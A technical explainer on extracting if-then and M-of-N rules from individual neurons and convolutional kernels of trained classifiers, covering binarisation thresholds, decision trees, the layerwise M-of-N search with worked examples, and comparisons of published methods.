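# Extracting Logical Rules from Individual Neurons in Deep Classifiers

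## What rules taken from neurons are, and the steps for getting them

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. Some rules use only the network's inputs, such as "if the tumour is larger than 2 cm and the patient is over 60, predict relapse". Others use the states of the network's neurons, such as "if kernel 12 is active and kernel 40 is not, the class is street". Researchers call a method decompositional when it builds its rules from the neurons inside the network.

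Rule extraction is older than deep learning. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988. Many more methods followed in the 1990s. The field then shrank, possibly because interest in neural networks did, and has grown again as people look for ways to explain deep networks. A wider review, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), covers 132 extraction methods for neural networks and other models that store what they have learned as arrays of numbers.

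### Neurons, kernels and class scores

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, to one of a fixed list of classes. A feedforward neural network does this in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer put out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a constant, the bias. (Many textbooks add the bias instead, with its sign flipped.) It then passes the result through a simple function g. For a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the activation is

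a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − b).

Networks around 1990 mostly used the logistic function for g, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its output levels off near 0 and near 1, so rules can treat those two levels as "inactive" and "active". Many later networks use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. Because ReLU's output has no upper limit, whoever extracts the rules has to choose the value above which a neuron counts as active.

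Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, detect patterns with kernels, small blocks of weights applied at every position in the picture. Each kernel's activations form a grid, with high values where its pattern occurs. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) used a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. Each kernel in the first layer covers a 5-by-5-pixel patch and produces 784 activations, one per position. To avoid writing 784 rules for one pattern, they treated the grid as one group of neurons and wrote a single rule for it.

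The last layer has one neuron per class, and each neuron outputs the score for its class. A function called softmax usually turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. The layers between the input and the last layer are the hidden layers.

### The vocabulary of rules

Rules are made of statements that are true or false, but an activation is a number. Binarisation turns the number into "true" or "false" by comparing it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, an activation of 0.7 becomes "true" and one of 0.2 becomes "false". The examples below come from an imagined classifier of photographs. In them, "wheel" is short for "the kernel that responds to wheels is active", and likewise for the other words.

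| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | A true-or-false statement about one neuron or input, or its negation | wheel; not foliage |
| Conjunction | Literals joined by "and" | wheel and kerb and not foliage |
| Antecedent | The condition part of a rule | "wheel and kerb" in "if wheel and kerb, then street" |
| Consequent | The conclusion part of a rule | "street" in the same rule |
| Disjunctive normal form | Conjunctions joined by "or" | (wheel and kerb) or (shopfront and not foliage) |
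| Negation as "not shown to be true" | "Not A" holds when nothing establishes A | no rule concludes "foliage" for this photograph, so "not foliage" holds |
| M-of-N rule | A rule that fires when at least M of its N literals are true | if at least 2 of {wheel, kerb, not foliage}, then street |

Several rules with the same consequent are equivalent to one formula in disjunctive normal form, since any one of them is enough for the conclusion. "Not" is read as in logic programming, where "not foliage" is true whenever "foliage" can't be derived. This reading makes no difference for a single binarised neuron, because its activation is either above the threshold or it isn't. It matters when "foliage" is itself the consequent of other rules, because if those rules miss the leaves in a photograph of a tree, "not foliage" is true of that photograph.

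M-of-N rules appear throughout this literature. The one in the table is equivalent to three conjunctions: wheel and kerb, wheel and not foliage, kerb and not foliage. Setting M equal to N gives an ordinary conjunction, and setting M to 1 gives an "or". The form suits neural networks because a neuron also adds up evidence and compares the total with a threshold. As Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out, an M-of-N rule is itself a very simple neuron with equal weights and a threshold of M.

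### From a decision tree to rules

Many extraction methods get their rules from a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that starts at a root and ends in leaves, each assigned a class. The standard algorithm for growing these trees is C4.5, and C5.0 is its more efficient successor. At each point, C4.5 picks the test with the largest information gain, meaning the largest drop in uncertainty about the class. For example, a set of five street photographs and five forest photographs has an uncertainty of one bit. If "kernel 12 is above 0.4" holds for four of the streets and one forest, each half of the split has an uncertainty of about 0.72 bits, so the test gains about 0.28 bits. The algorithm tries other kernels and thresholds, keeps the best test, and repeats the procedure within each half until a branch holds only one class or too few examples to split.

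Each path from the root to a leaf is one rule. The tests along the path, joined by "and", form the antecedent, and the leaf's class is the consequent. A tree that tests kernel 12 first and then, for photographs that pass, kernel 40, might give three:

- if kernel 12 is at most 0.4, then forest;
- if kernel 12 is above 0.4 and kernel 40 is above 0.1, then forest;
- if kernel 12 is above 0.4 and kernel 40 is at most 0.1, then street.

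Every photograph satisfies exactly one of these rules. That may no longer hold if the rules are shortened by deleting literals, which is easier to do with separate rules than inside a tree. One photograph may then satisfy two rules that predict different classes. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, settle such conflicts by majority vote and give a default class to any input that satisfies no rule.

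C4.5 can build a tree from hidden-layer activations as well as from raw inputs. If each row of the training data lists a hidden layer's activations and is labeled with the network's own answer instead of the true class, the tree describes how the network gets from that layer to its answer. The method of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues starts by building such a tree for every hidden layer.

### Rules from inside and from outside

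Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed the classification that most later reviews follow. It compares methods on five criteria, including the form of the rules and the algorithm's computational complexity. The one that has lasted is translucency, the extent to which a method uses the network's internal structure.

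Pedagogical methods learn rules that connect a network's inputs to its outputs without examining its internals. The standard example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It queries the network and grows a decision tree from the outputs. Decompositional methods find rules for individual hidden and output neurons, and in the full version they then combine these into rules from input to output. Eclectic methods examine the neurons but write rules that connect inputs directly to outputs.

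The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list the M-of-N extraction of the early 1990s as eclectic, a hybrid of the other two kinds, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez call the same work decompositional because it derives rules from the weights of hidden neurons. The decompositional label fits the definitions better, because the method produces a separate rule for each hidden and output neuron.

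Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, says that layer-by-layer work can be tedious and slow. He recommends pedagogical methods, which use only a network's inputs and outputs, for deep networks because the number of hidden layers does not affect them. However, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that these methods discard the successive descriptions of the input that a trained network holds, one per layer. This is a serious loss for images. A rule about pixels ("pixel 312 is brighter than 0.4") explains very little, while a rule about kernels can refer to wheels and leaves, if the kernels do respond to such things. Pedagogical methods would also give the same rules for two networks that reach identical answers by different internal routes, so a person who wants to find a fault in the route needs to examine the neurons. Odense and d'Avila Garcez similarly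 argue that the exact reasoning of a network could expose deficiencies in current models and in the algorithms that train them.

The main objection is that networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so a rule about any one of them has no clear meaning. Odense and d'Avila Garcez's results partly support this objection. They often found no short, accurate rules for the internal layers, though they extracted very compact ones from the final softmax layer.

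### The first methods and the cost of searching

The early decompositional methods extracted rules from the weights of small networks. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) describes KT, an algorithm for networks with one or more layers. KT produces confirming rules, which conclude that something is the case, and disconfirming rules, which conclude that it is not. Fu tried it on detecting wind shear, a sudden change of wind that endangers aircraft, with infrared sensors.

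Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, explain the search that such methods perform. The methods assume that every neuron is either fully on (activation near 1) or off (near 0). A neuron is then on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than its bias. The methods search for every minimal set of conditions that guarantees the neuron is on, whatever the values of the remaining inputs.

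Suppose a "street" neuron has a bias of 3 and four inputs: wheel, kerb and shopfront, each with weight 2, and foliage, with weight −2. No single input is enough. Wheel and kerb together give 4, but foliage would reduce the total to 2, so the rule must add "not foliage". The other two pairs of positive inputs need the same condition. All three together give 6, or 4 with foliage present, so that set needs no extra condition. The search returns four rules, and the single rule "at least 3 of {wheel, kerb, shopfront, not foliage}" covers them all.

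With four inputs the search is trivial. But each input's literal can be either in the antecedent or out of it, so n inputs give 2ⁿ candidate sets. The sign of each weight determines whether its literal is negated; otherwise there would be 3ⁿ. Twenty inputs give about a million sets. Each neuron above a hidden layer of 128 neurons, a small layer by later standards, has more than 10³⁸. Early programs therefore limited the search. In 1988, Saito and Nakano capped the number of literals in a rule. Towell and Shavlik object that a cap suited to one problem may not suit another, and that in one of their own problems even the lowest safe cap could mean examining more than 100,000 sets.

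Their alternative avoids most of the search by grouping inputs with similar weights. The algorithm replaces each weight in a group with the group's average, deletes groups that cannot change whether the neuron is on, retrains only the biases to correct for these changes, and then writes one rule per neuron. In their worked example, a neuron has seven inputs, four with weights around 1.1 and three around 6.1. The four small inputs add at most 4.4, so one large input plus all the small ones reaches 10.5, which is below the bias. Two large inputs reach 12.2, which exceeds it. The small inputs therefore cannot change whether the neuron is on, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 large ones". When two groups remain, the algorithm lists the combinations that turn the neuron on. If four inputs have weights of 5.1, three others have weights of 3.5, and the total must exceed 10, then two from the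 first group are enough, or one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second.

Towell and Shavlik estimate that the computation their method needs grows roughly as the cube of the number of inputs per neuron, while the subset search grows exponentially. However, their networks suited the method because each began as a set of hand-written rules, which fixed its wiring and initial weights before training. The hidden neurons therefore had names from the start, and the weights tended to fall into loose clusters. An ordinary network has neither advantage, and later searches for M-of-N rules rank the inputs by weight instead of relying on clusters.

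### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Nearly every experiment measures fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share on which an answer, from the rules or from the network, matches the true label. Rules with high fidelity can still be more or less accurate than the network. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly and the rules agree with it on 95. The rules may be right on as few as 85, if all five disagreements are on photographs the network got right, or as many as 95, if the rules correct five of its mistakes. Accuracy matters more when the rules are meant as a readable replacement for the network. Fidelity matters more when they are meant to explain it, because faithful rules must also reproduce its mistakes.

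Researchers use the size of a rule set as a proxy for its readability, but they measure size differently. Some count the rules, some count the total literals, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report the number of rules together with their average length. The choice matters a great deal for M-of-N rules. For example, Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted a 5-of-13 rule for one neuron of their clothing network. This is a single rule with 13 literals, but they count it in disjunctive normal form, where it becomes 1,287 conjunctions with 6,435 literals.

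Towell and Shavlik used all three measurements in experiments on two tasks: recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, and splice junctions, where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA. On the training examples for promoters, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99% of the time and the rules from the subset search 87%; for splice junctions, the figures were 93% and 86%. On new examples, the M-of-N rules were statistically indistinguishable from the networks in accuracy on both tasks, while the subset rules were clearly worse. Individual subset rules were often easier to read than M-of-N rules, but there were far too many of them. For promoters, the subset search produced 322 rules with 1,582 literals, whereas the M-of-N set had fewer rules than the hand-written set from which the network had started.

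The M-of-N rules were less faithful on inputs that the network got wrong, where they gave the network's answer only 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters. They were therefore a poor guide to the network's errors, which are often what a user most wants explained.

### The order of work

Methods differ in how they carry out each step, and some skip one, but the work usually runs in this order:

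1. Choose the layers. Rules may cover only the last hidden layer and the classes, or every layer back to the input.
2. Binarise the activations, with a threshold for each neuron or kernel.
3. Induce rules that predict a class, or the state of a later neuron, from the binarised neurons, by growing a tree, by searching the weights or with a program that learns logical rules. Tree methods often merge this step with the previous one, because the tree picks its own thresholds.
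4. Join the layers, if there are several, by replacing each literal about a later neuron with the conditions on earlier ones that make it true.
5. Name the neurons, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them, so that "kernel 12" can become "wheel".
6. Check the rules on inputs that played no part in building them: their fidelity, their accuracy, their size, and whether the names hold up.

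## Deciding when a neuron counts as active

Binarisation turns each activation into "true" or "false", and the program that writes the rules uses only these values. If two inputs produce the same values, no later step can distinguish them.

Suppose a network computes its score for "street" by subtracting the activation of a foliage kernel from that of a wheel kernel, and answers "street" if the score is positive and "forest" otherwise. One photograph gives 9 for wheel and 5 for foliage, so the answer is "street". Another gives 5 for wheel and 9 for foliage, so the answer is "forest". With a threshold of 4.5 for both kernels, both photographs become "wheel and foliage", so no rule about these two literals can match the network on both. With a threshold of 6, the first would become "wheel and not foliage" and the second "foliage and not wheel", so a rule could distinguish them.

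Image classifiers lose accuracy when rules replace their last layers. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) call binarisation after training the root cause of this loss. Across seven sets of images, their baseline networks averaged 90% accuracy and the rules 78%. When they instead trained the networks to push each kernel towards 0 or 1, the gap shrank to about 3 points. This supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because the new training also assigned particular kernels to each class, which by itself makes rules easier to find.

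### Reducing a kernel to one number

A single neuron has one activation per input, so a threshold can directly decide whether it is active, but a kernel has a grid of activations. VGG16, the convolutional network used in most of the image experiments, has 512 kernels in its last convolutional layer, and each produces a 14-by-14 grid for a 224-by-224-pixel image. Using one literal for each position in each kernel's grid would require 100,352 literals.

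Most methods therefore replace each grid with its norm, a single number that measures the overall size of its values. ERIC (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in the grid. NeSyFOLD (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. Townsend et al. tried both in preliminary experiments and got higher fidelity with L1.

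The norm discards position, so a wheel in the bottom left corner gives the same number as the same wheel in the top right. This does little harm when the task is to recognise a street, but a rule over norms can't express that one pattern lies above another. *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, d'Avila Garcez and Townsend, 2022) recovers some of the lost information afterwards, although the literal in the rule still has no position. For each kernel, it combines the grids of the ten training images with the highest norms into a "fingerprint", a map of where the kernel usually responds. The map is useful only because the paper's faces and chest X-rays are all frontal views, so a jaw or a lung is always in roughly the same place.

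The L1 norm can also be the same for one strong response and several weak ones. For example, a grid with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and a grid with the values 1, 1, 1, 1 both have an L1 norm of 4. The L2 norm distinguishes them, giving 4 for the first and 2 for the second. Max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps only the largest value in each small block of the grid, also distinguishes them, since the norms after pooling are 4 and 1.

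ERIC computes its norms after pooling wherever a pooling layer follows the kernels. Townsend and colleagues extracted rules from each of layers 8 to 13 of VGG16 and found that accuracy generally rose towards the later layers, with a spike at layer 10. Pooling follows layers 10 and 13, so they suggest that pooling before binarisation may help. This is only weak evidence, because they compared different layers rather than the same layer with and without pooling.

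Odense and d'Avila Garcez represent the kernel by a single neuron from the grid rather than by a norm. They choose the neuron whose best threshold gives the most information about the network's answer. This keeps information about position but ignores the rest of the grid. If the chosen neuron is inactive, the pattern is missing from one patch of the picture but may still be present elsewhere.

### Thresholds from the mean and the spread

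The simplest threshold is an average. If a kernel has norms a₁ to aₙ on the n training images, ERIC sets its threshold θ to the mean:

θ = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n.

The kernel counts as active on an image if its norm there is greater than θ. NeSyFOLD uses a weighted sum of the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the norms spread around the mean:

θ = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation.

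The weights are adjustable settings, but Padalkar and colleagues used 0.6 and 0.7 for all their datasets.

Suppose a kernel has norms of 9, 8, 7 and 2 on four photographs of streets, and 5, 3, 1 and 1 on four photographs of forests. The mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 3, so ERIC's threshold is 4.5 and NeSyFOLD's is 2.7 + 2.1 = 4.8. With either threshold, the kernel is active on three of the streets and one of the forests.

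The formulas differ more on other kernels. With these weights, NeSyFOLD's threshold is above the mean only if the standard deviation is more than four sevenths of the mean. If a kernel's norms hardly vary, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, NeSyFOLD's threshold is 3.05. The kernel is then active on almost every image, so it doesn't help the rule learner distinguish between them. ERIC's threshold falls in the middle of the small variations, so the resulting literal is true about half the time, even if the variations are noise. At the other extreme, a kernel might have a norm of 8 on one image in ten and 1 on the rest. The mean is 1.7, while NeSyFOLD's threshold is about 2.5, so weak responses that should not count can be larger without making the kernel active.

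Neither formula uses the classes, so neither can be relied on to put the threshold where the classes separate. In the example, weights of 1 and 0.5 would put the threshold at 6 and move the forest to the inactive side, but the mean and standard deviation give no reason to choose those weights. Ngan and his co-authors, who keep ERIC's mean, note that one could also set custom thresholds or learn them.

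### Thresholds from the classes

Other methods try many thresholds and keep the one that best separates the classes. They differ in how they measure separation.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez use information gain, the drop in uncertainty about the class. The uncertainty of a set of images is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the classes in the set. A threshold t splits n images into n₊ active ones with uncertainty H₊ and n₋ inactive ones with uncertainty H₋. Its gain is

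gain(t) = H − (n₊/n) H₊ − (n₋/n) H₋.

The classes here are the network's own answers, not the true labels.

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, use a measure that they call purity. For a neuron and a class,

purity(t) = share of the class with activation at least t + share of all other inputs with activation below t.

A perfect split has a purity of 2, while a neuron that is always on or always off has a purity of 1. The method searches the possible thresholds for each neuron and class, then keeps the neurons with the highest purity for that class.

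For the eight photographs, with purity measured for "street", the possible thresholds give:

| Active if the norm is at least | Streets active | Forests active | Purity | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.75 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
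| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |

ERIC's threshold of 4.5 and NeSyFOLD's of 4.8 produce the same split as the row for 5, with a purity of 1.5 and a gain of 0.19. Both measures are highest at 7, where purity is 1.75 and gain is 0.55, but they rank the other rows differently. Purity is 1.5 at thresholds of 8, 5 and 2, while gain is higher at 8 and 2 than at 5 because those two thresholds each leave a group with only one class.

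Purity also distinguishes kernels that are active on a class from kernels that are inactive on it, which gain does not. A kernel that is active on every forest and on no street has the highest possible gain, but its purity for "street" never exceeds 1. Such a kernel would still be useful in a rule for streets, as "not kernel 40". Purity has an advantage when one class is much smaller than the rest combined. With ten classes of equal size, each class has only a tenth of the images but still contributes half of its purity score.

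Even the best threshold can have a low score. For one first-layer kernel in the clothing network of Odense and d'Avila Garcez, the most informative of the 784 neurons had a gain of 0.015 at a threshold of 0.0004. The literal then roughly means "the activation is positive", and by itself gives almost no information about the kind of clothing. Later layers tend to do better. In a six-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that Geng and colleagues tested on tweets, average purity rose with depth from 1.1 to 1.8, and the accuracy of the rules rose from about 40% to 80%.

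Decision-tree learning sets the threshold for each test automatically. CRED, an early method that relies on this, grows a C4.5 tree that predicts the class from the hidden neurons' activations. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) gives an example of the resulting rules: if a₁ > 0.5 and a₂ > 0.6, then class y₁.

On the eight photographs, a tree would begin with the best split in the table and put its threshold between 5 and 7. The data don't determine the exact value, so a new photograph with a norm of 6 could fall on either side. The tree could then isolate the remaining street, whose norm is 2, by adding the tests "above 1" and "at most 2". Those tests would fit one photograph and probably fail on new ones. Setting a minimum number of examples that the algorithm may split prevents this, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues adjust that minimum to control the size of their trees.

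### One threshold or several

In ERIC and NeSyFOLD, each kernel has one threshold, so "kernel 12 is active" means the same thing in every rule and a person has to interpret it only once. NEUROLOGIC may give a neuron a different threshold for each class, and a tree may give it a different one at each test. Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose an input neuron's threshold separately for each later neuron that a rule explains, using the value with the largest information gain about that later neuron's literal.

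Separate thresholds fit each rule better but cause extra work when a method joins several layers. If one rule uses "neuron 7 is above 0.2" and another uses "neuron 7 is above 0.6", the method has to explain two literals in terms of earlier layers instead of one. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) lets C5.0 choose the thresholds and includes the threshold in each literal's name, and each literal then needs its own rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez extract their rules one layer at a time and point out that a full hierarchy could use a single threshold per neuron.

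Another option is to give every neuron the same small set of literals from the start. *Supervised Hebbian learning in Deep Counterstream Associative Networks* (2026) describes this for the pixels of an input image, where several thresholds or intervals turn one brightness value into several true-or-false values and so preserve more of the brightness information. The same idea would work for neurons. In the example, thresholds of 7 and 2 together divide the photographs into a group of three streets, a group of one street and two forests, and a group of two forests. The gain rises from 0.55 to 0.66 bits, but the rule learner has twice as many literals to search.

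Whether to use class labels to set the threshold is a separate choice. A mean threshold needs no labels and stays the same if someone later regroups the classes. Thresholds chosen using labels separate the classes better on the training images, but part of that improvement may be luck, especially with hundreds of kernels and few images, so they need checking on new images. If the rules are meant to explain the network, the network's own predictions are a better choice of labels than the true ones, which would favour thresholds that separate classes the network confuses.

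### How a bad threshold shows

The easiest check is to measure the share of training images on which each neuron is active. A neuron that is active on nearly all of them, or on almost none, can contribute almost nothing to a rule. Its activation may barely change from image to image, but if it varies a lot, the threshold is in the wrong place.

Padalkar and colleagues showed in a 2025 experiment what can happen without a proper threshold. Their program normally subtracts the threshold from a kernel's norm, applies the logistic function and rounds the result to 0 or 1. In one variant they left out the subtraction. Because a norm is never negative, the logistic function then never gives less than 0.5, which makes it hard to tell kernels that should be off from those that should be on. The rules were still 94% accurate with two classes, but only 17% accurate with 43 kinds of traffic sign, although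 the network itself still classified 94% of the signs correctly. With ten kinds of room the rules were only 8% accurate, but the network's own accuracy had dropped to 21%, so the missing threshold had damaged the training as well.

Another sign of badly chosen thresholds is that accuracy falls as soon as binarised values replace the activations. To check for this before extracting any rules, one can train a simple classifier on the activation norms and another of the same kind on their binarised versions. If the second is much less accurate, the loss comes from binarisation, and a better rule learner won't recover it. If both classifiers are accurate but the rules are not, the thresholds are probably fine.

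The loss can also build up across layers. Townsend and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they extended their rules from the last convolutional layer back to earlier ones, presumably because each added layer meant more binarised kernels. Within a single layer, however, longer rules, which draw on more kernels, were more accurate.

A plot of the norms shows where a threshold falls among them. Ngan and colleagues plotted one kernel's norms for 2,000 photographs of faces, half labelled female and half male, and drew the mean as a line. Most of the male faces were above the line and most of the female faces below it, so the mean worked reasonably well as a threshold for that kernel. The plot also shows how far each face is from the line, which the literal discards. If a face is very close to the line, a slight change in the picture could turn "true" into "false".

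## Explaining one neuron by the neurons that feed it

Once every neuron has a threshold, the next step is to describe when each neuron is active with a rule about the neurons that feed it. Trying every subset of the inputs takes too long, and Towell and Shavlik's clustering suits networks whose weights fall into groups. Odense and d'Avila Garcez avoid both problems by scoring a fairly short, fixed list of M-of-N rules for each neuron. This made the method fast enough to run on every layer of small convolutional networks, so they could see which layers short rules work for.

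### The search

For a target neuron with n inputs, the search has seven steps:

1. Run the network on a sample of inputs, and record the activations and the network's answers.
2. Set the target's threshold by information gain about the network's answer. This defines the target literal, H.
3. Set each input neuron's threshold by information gain about H.
4. Negate the literal of every input whose weight is negative.
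5. Sort the literals by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
6. For each N from 1 to n, take the first N literals and try every M from 1 to N. Add one rule that is always true and one that is always false.
7. Keep the rule with the lowest loss, where

loss = error + β × complexity.

The error is the share of sampled inputs on which the rule and the neuron give different values for H. It includes cases where the neuron is active but the rule doesn't fire. If only false positives counted, a rule that never fires would have zero error.

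The complexity depends on the number of literals in the rule's disjunctive normal form. This is M × C(N, M), where C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M things from N. It grows very fast, so Odense and d'Avila Garcez take its logarithm and divide by the largest value possible with n inputs:

complexity = log(M × C(N, M)) / log(K × C(n, K)), where K is (n + 1)/2, rounded up.

Complexity ranges from 0 for a single literal to 1 for the longest possible rule. The user sets β to control how much accuracy to give up for a shorter rule. At β = 0 the search returns the most accurate rule on the list, however long it is. At a very high β it returns a single literal or one of the two trivial rules.

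### A neuron with 25 inputs

Each first-layer neuron in the Fashion-MNIST network receives a 5-by-5-pixel patch, so it has 25 inputs. The longest possible rule has M = 13 and expands to about 67.6 million literals. For one such neuron, Odense and d'Avila Garcez found three rules as they raised β:

| Rule | Literals when expanded | Complexity | Error | Lowest loss of the three when β is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
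| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025 | below 0.05 |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043 | between 0.05 and 0.63 |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | above 0.63 |

The limits in the last column are the values of β at which two rules have equal loss. For the two longer rules, 0.025 + 0.49β equals 0.043 + 0.14β when β is about 0.05. The 3-of-4 rule is the natural choice because it removes nearly all the length and adds less than two percentage points of error.

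That reading treats the errors as fractions. Odense and d'Avila Garcez print them with percent signs, but the signs are almost certainly a slip. If the errors were percentages, a rule about one pixel would be wrong on only about one patch in 770, and any β above 0.0063 would select it. For the final layer of their network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they print an average error of "0.013%", but their results table gives 98.7% accuracy for similar rules, which is an error of 0.013 as a fraction. *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* (Odense, 2019), a doctoral thesis covering the same experiments, equates an error of 0.061 with 93.9% accuracy for a different first-layer neuron.

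The neuron in the thesis was harder to describe. Its most accurate rule, a 3-of-6, had an error of 0.061, compared with 0.077 for a 2-of-4 rule, 0.100 for a 2-of-3 rule and 0.330 for a single pixel. On one sample patch, four of the six literals were true, so the 3-of-6 rule predicted "active". This was correct, because the neuron's activation was 0.474, above its threshold of 0.134.

### What sorting by weight saves and misses

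With the signs fixed by the weights, 25 inputs allow about 419 million different M-of-N rules. Sorting the inputs by weight reduces these to 325, plus the two trivial ones, because a rule with N literals must use the inputs with the N largest weights. For n inputs the list has n(n + 1)/2 rules, so it grows quadratically rather than exponentially. A neuron with 1,024 inputs has about 525,000 rules to score. Since the list is known in advance, many processors can score different parts of it in parallel.

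Odense proves that sorting loses no accuracy if the inputs are binary and every combination of them counts equally. The proof compares two rules that differ in only one literal. Suppose one rule contains "wheel", with weight 3, where the other contains "kerb", with weight 2. The rules can disagree only when exactly one of these two literals is true and exactly M − 1 of the shared literals are true. Such inputs come in pairs that differ only in whether "wheel" or "kerb" is true, and the neuron's total is higher by 1 for the input with "wheel". If the neuron is active for only one input in the pair, it must be that one, so the "wheel" rule is right on both inputs and the "kerb" rule is wrong on both. If the neuron is active for both or for neither, each rule makes one mistake. The rule with the larger weight therefore never makes more mistakes than the other.

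Real inputs are correlated, so the proof does not apply to them. Suppose a kernel for wheels and a kernel for tyres are always active together, each with weight 3, while kerb has weight 2 and the bias is 7. The neuron is active exactly when wheel, tyre and kerb are, so "wheel and kerb" would describe it perfectly. But the search has to add tyre before kerb, so its best two-literal rule leaves out kerb, and it finds a perfect rule only with all three literals. More duplicates of the wheel kernel would make the rule even longer. Thresholds can cause a similar problem, because a literal that is nearly always true is little help in predicting when the neuron is active, even if its weight is large.

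Some neurons match no M-of-N rule. If wheel has weight 2, kerb and shopfront have weight 1 each, and the bias is 1.5, the neuron is active for wheel alone or for kerb and shopfront together. M-of-N rules give all their literals equal weight, so even the best one is wrong on one of the eight possible inputs.

A decision tree can express this neuron exactly. For each neuron's literal, *xDNN(ASP)* uses C5.0 to grow a tree that predicts it from the previous layer's activations, then keeps only the rules that conclude the literal is true. However, a tree can't express a count compactly, so reproducing a 5-of-13 rule exactly would take at least 1,287 branches ending in "true".

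### Comparison with an optimal search

To measure how much these restrictions worsen the rules, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their method with CORELS, an algorithm that searches lists of if-then rules. CORELS calculates a lower bound on the loss of each partial list and drops those that cannot beat the best list found so far. The result is provably optimal for the chosen settings, which include the maximum number of literals per rule.

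The experiments used three small networks. One rates used cars and has hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. Another predicts where in an *E. coli* bacterium a protein is found and has 100 hidden neurons. The third recognises DNA promoters and has 25 hidden neurons. Fidelity in the table is each rule's agreement with the neuron it describes, averaged over neurons.

| Layer | CORELS: fidelity (complexity) | M-of-N: fidelity (complexity) |
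|---|---|---|
| Cars, layer 1 | 93.4% (0.124) | 90.3% (0.131) |
| Cars, layer 1, shorter rules | 87.3% (0.040) | 85.4% (0.031) |
| Cars, layer 2 | 99.1% (0.053) | 98.4% (0.057) |
| *E. coli* | 91.6% (0.165) | 89.4% (0.132) |
| DNA promoters | ran out of memory | 89% (0.239) |

The M-of-N rules were about 1 to 3 points less faithful. On one setting for the cars, CORELS took half an hour and the M-of-N search took a second. For DNA promoters, the M-of-N search took 700 seconds. These results suggest that when the search finds no good rule for a neuron, restricting it to sorted M-of-N rules is usually a small part of the reason. However, the evidence comes from tables with few columns, and neighbouring pixels or kernels in an image network are likely to be more correlated.

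### Layer by layer on MNIST

Odense and d'Avila Garcez then trained three networks on MNIST. Each had two convolutional layers with 16 and 8 kernels, a layer of 128 neurons, and a softmax layer with one neuron per digit. The first network used ReLU in its convolutional layers. The second used tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. For the third, they trained the first three layers as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without labels, and then trained the softmax layer to classify the digits. They gave each layer's rules the network's real activations as input, so errors from earlier layers could not build up.

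The lowest achievable error in each layer was about the same for ReLU and tanh, but the tanh network's rules could be made much shorter before their error rose. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that because tanh levels off, fewer inputs have a slight effect. In both networks, the 128-neuron layer was clearly the hardest to describe. Many inputs to its neurons seemed too weak to include in a rule, yet together they often changed whether a neuron was active. Only the final layer had rules that were both short and accurate.

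The autoencoder reversed part of this pattern. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe. Its medium-length rules were slightly better than the tanh network's, with an error of 6.1% at a complexity of 0.144, against 6.6% at 0.18. For very short rules the tanh network did better. But no rule of any length described the autoencoder's final layer accurately. Odense and d'Avila Garcez list autoencoders in their abstract among the networks with easily explained final layers, but their results, which Odense repeats in the thesis, contradict this.

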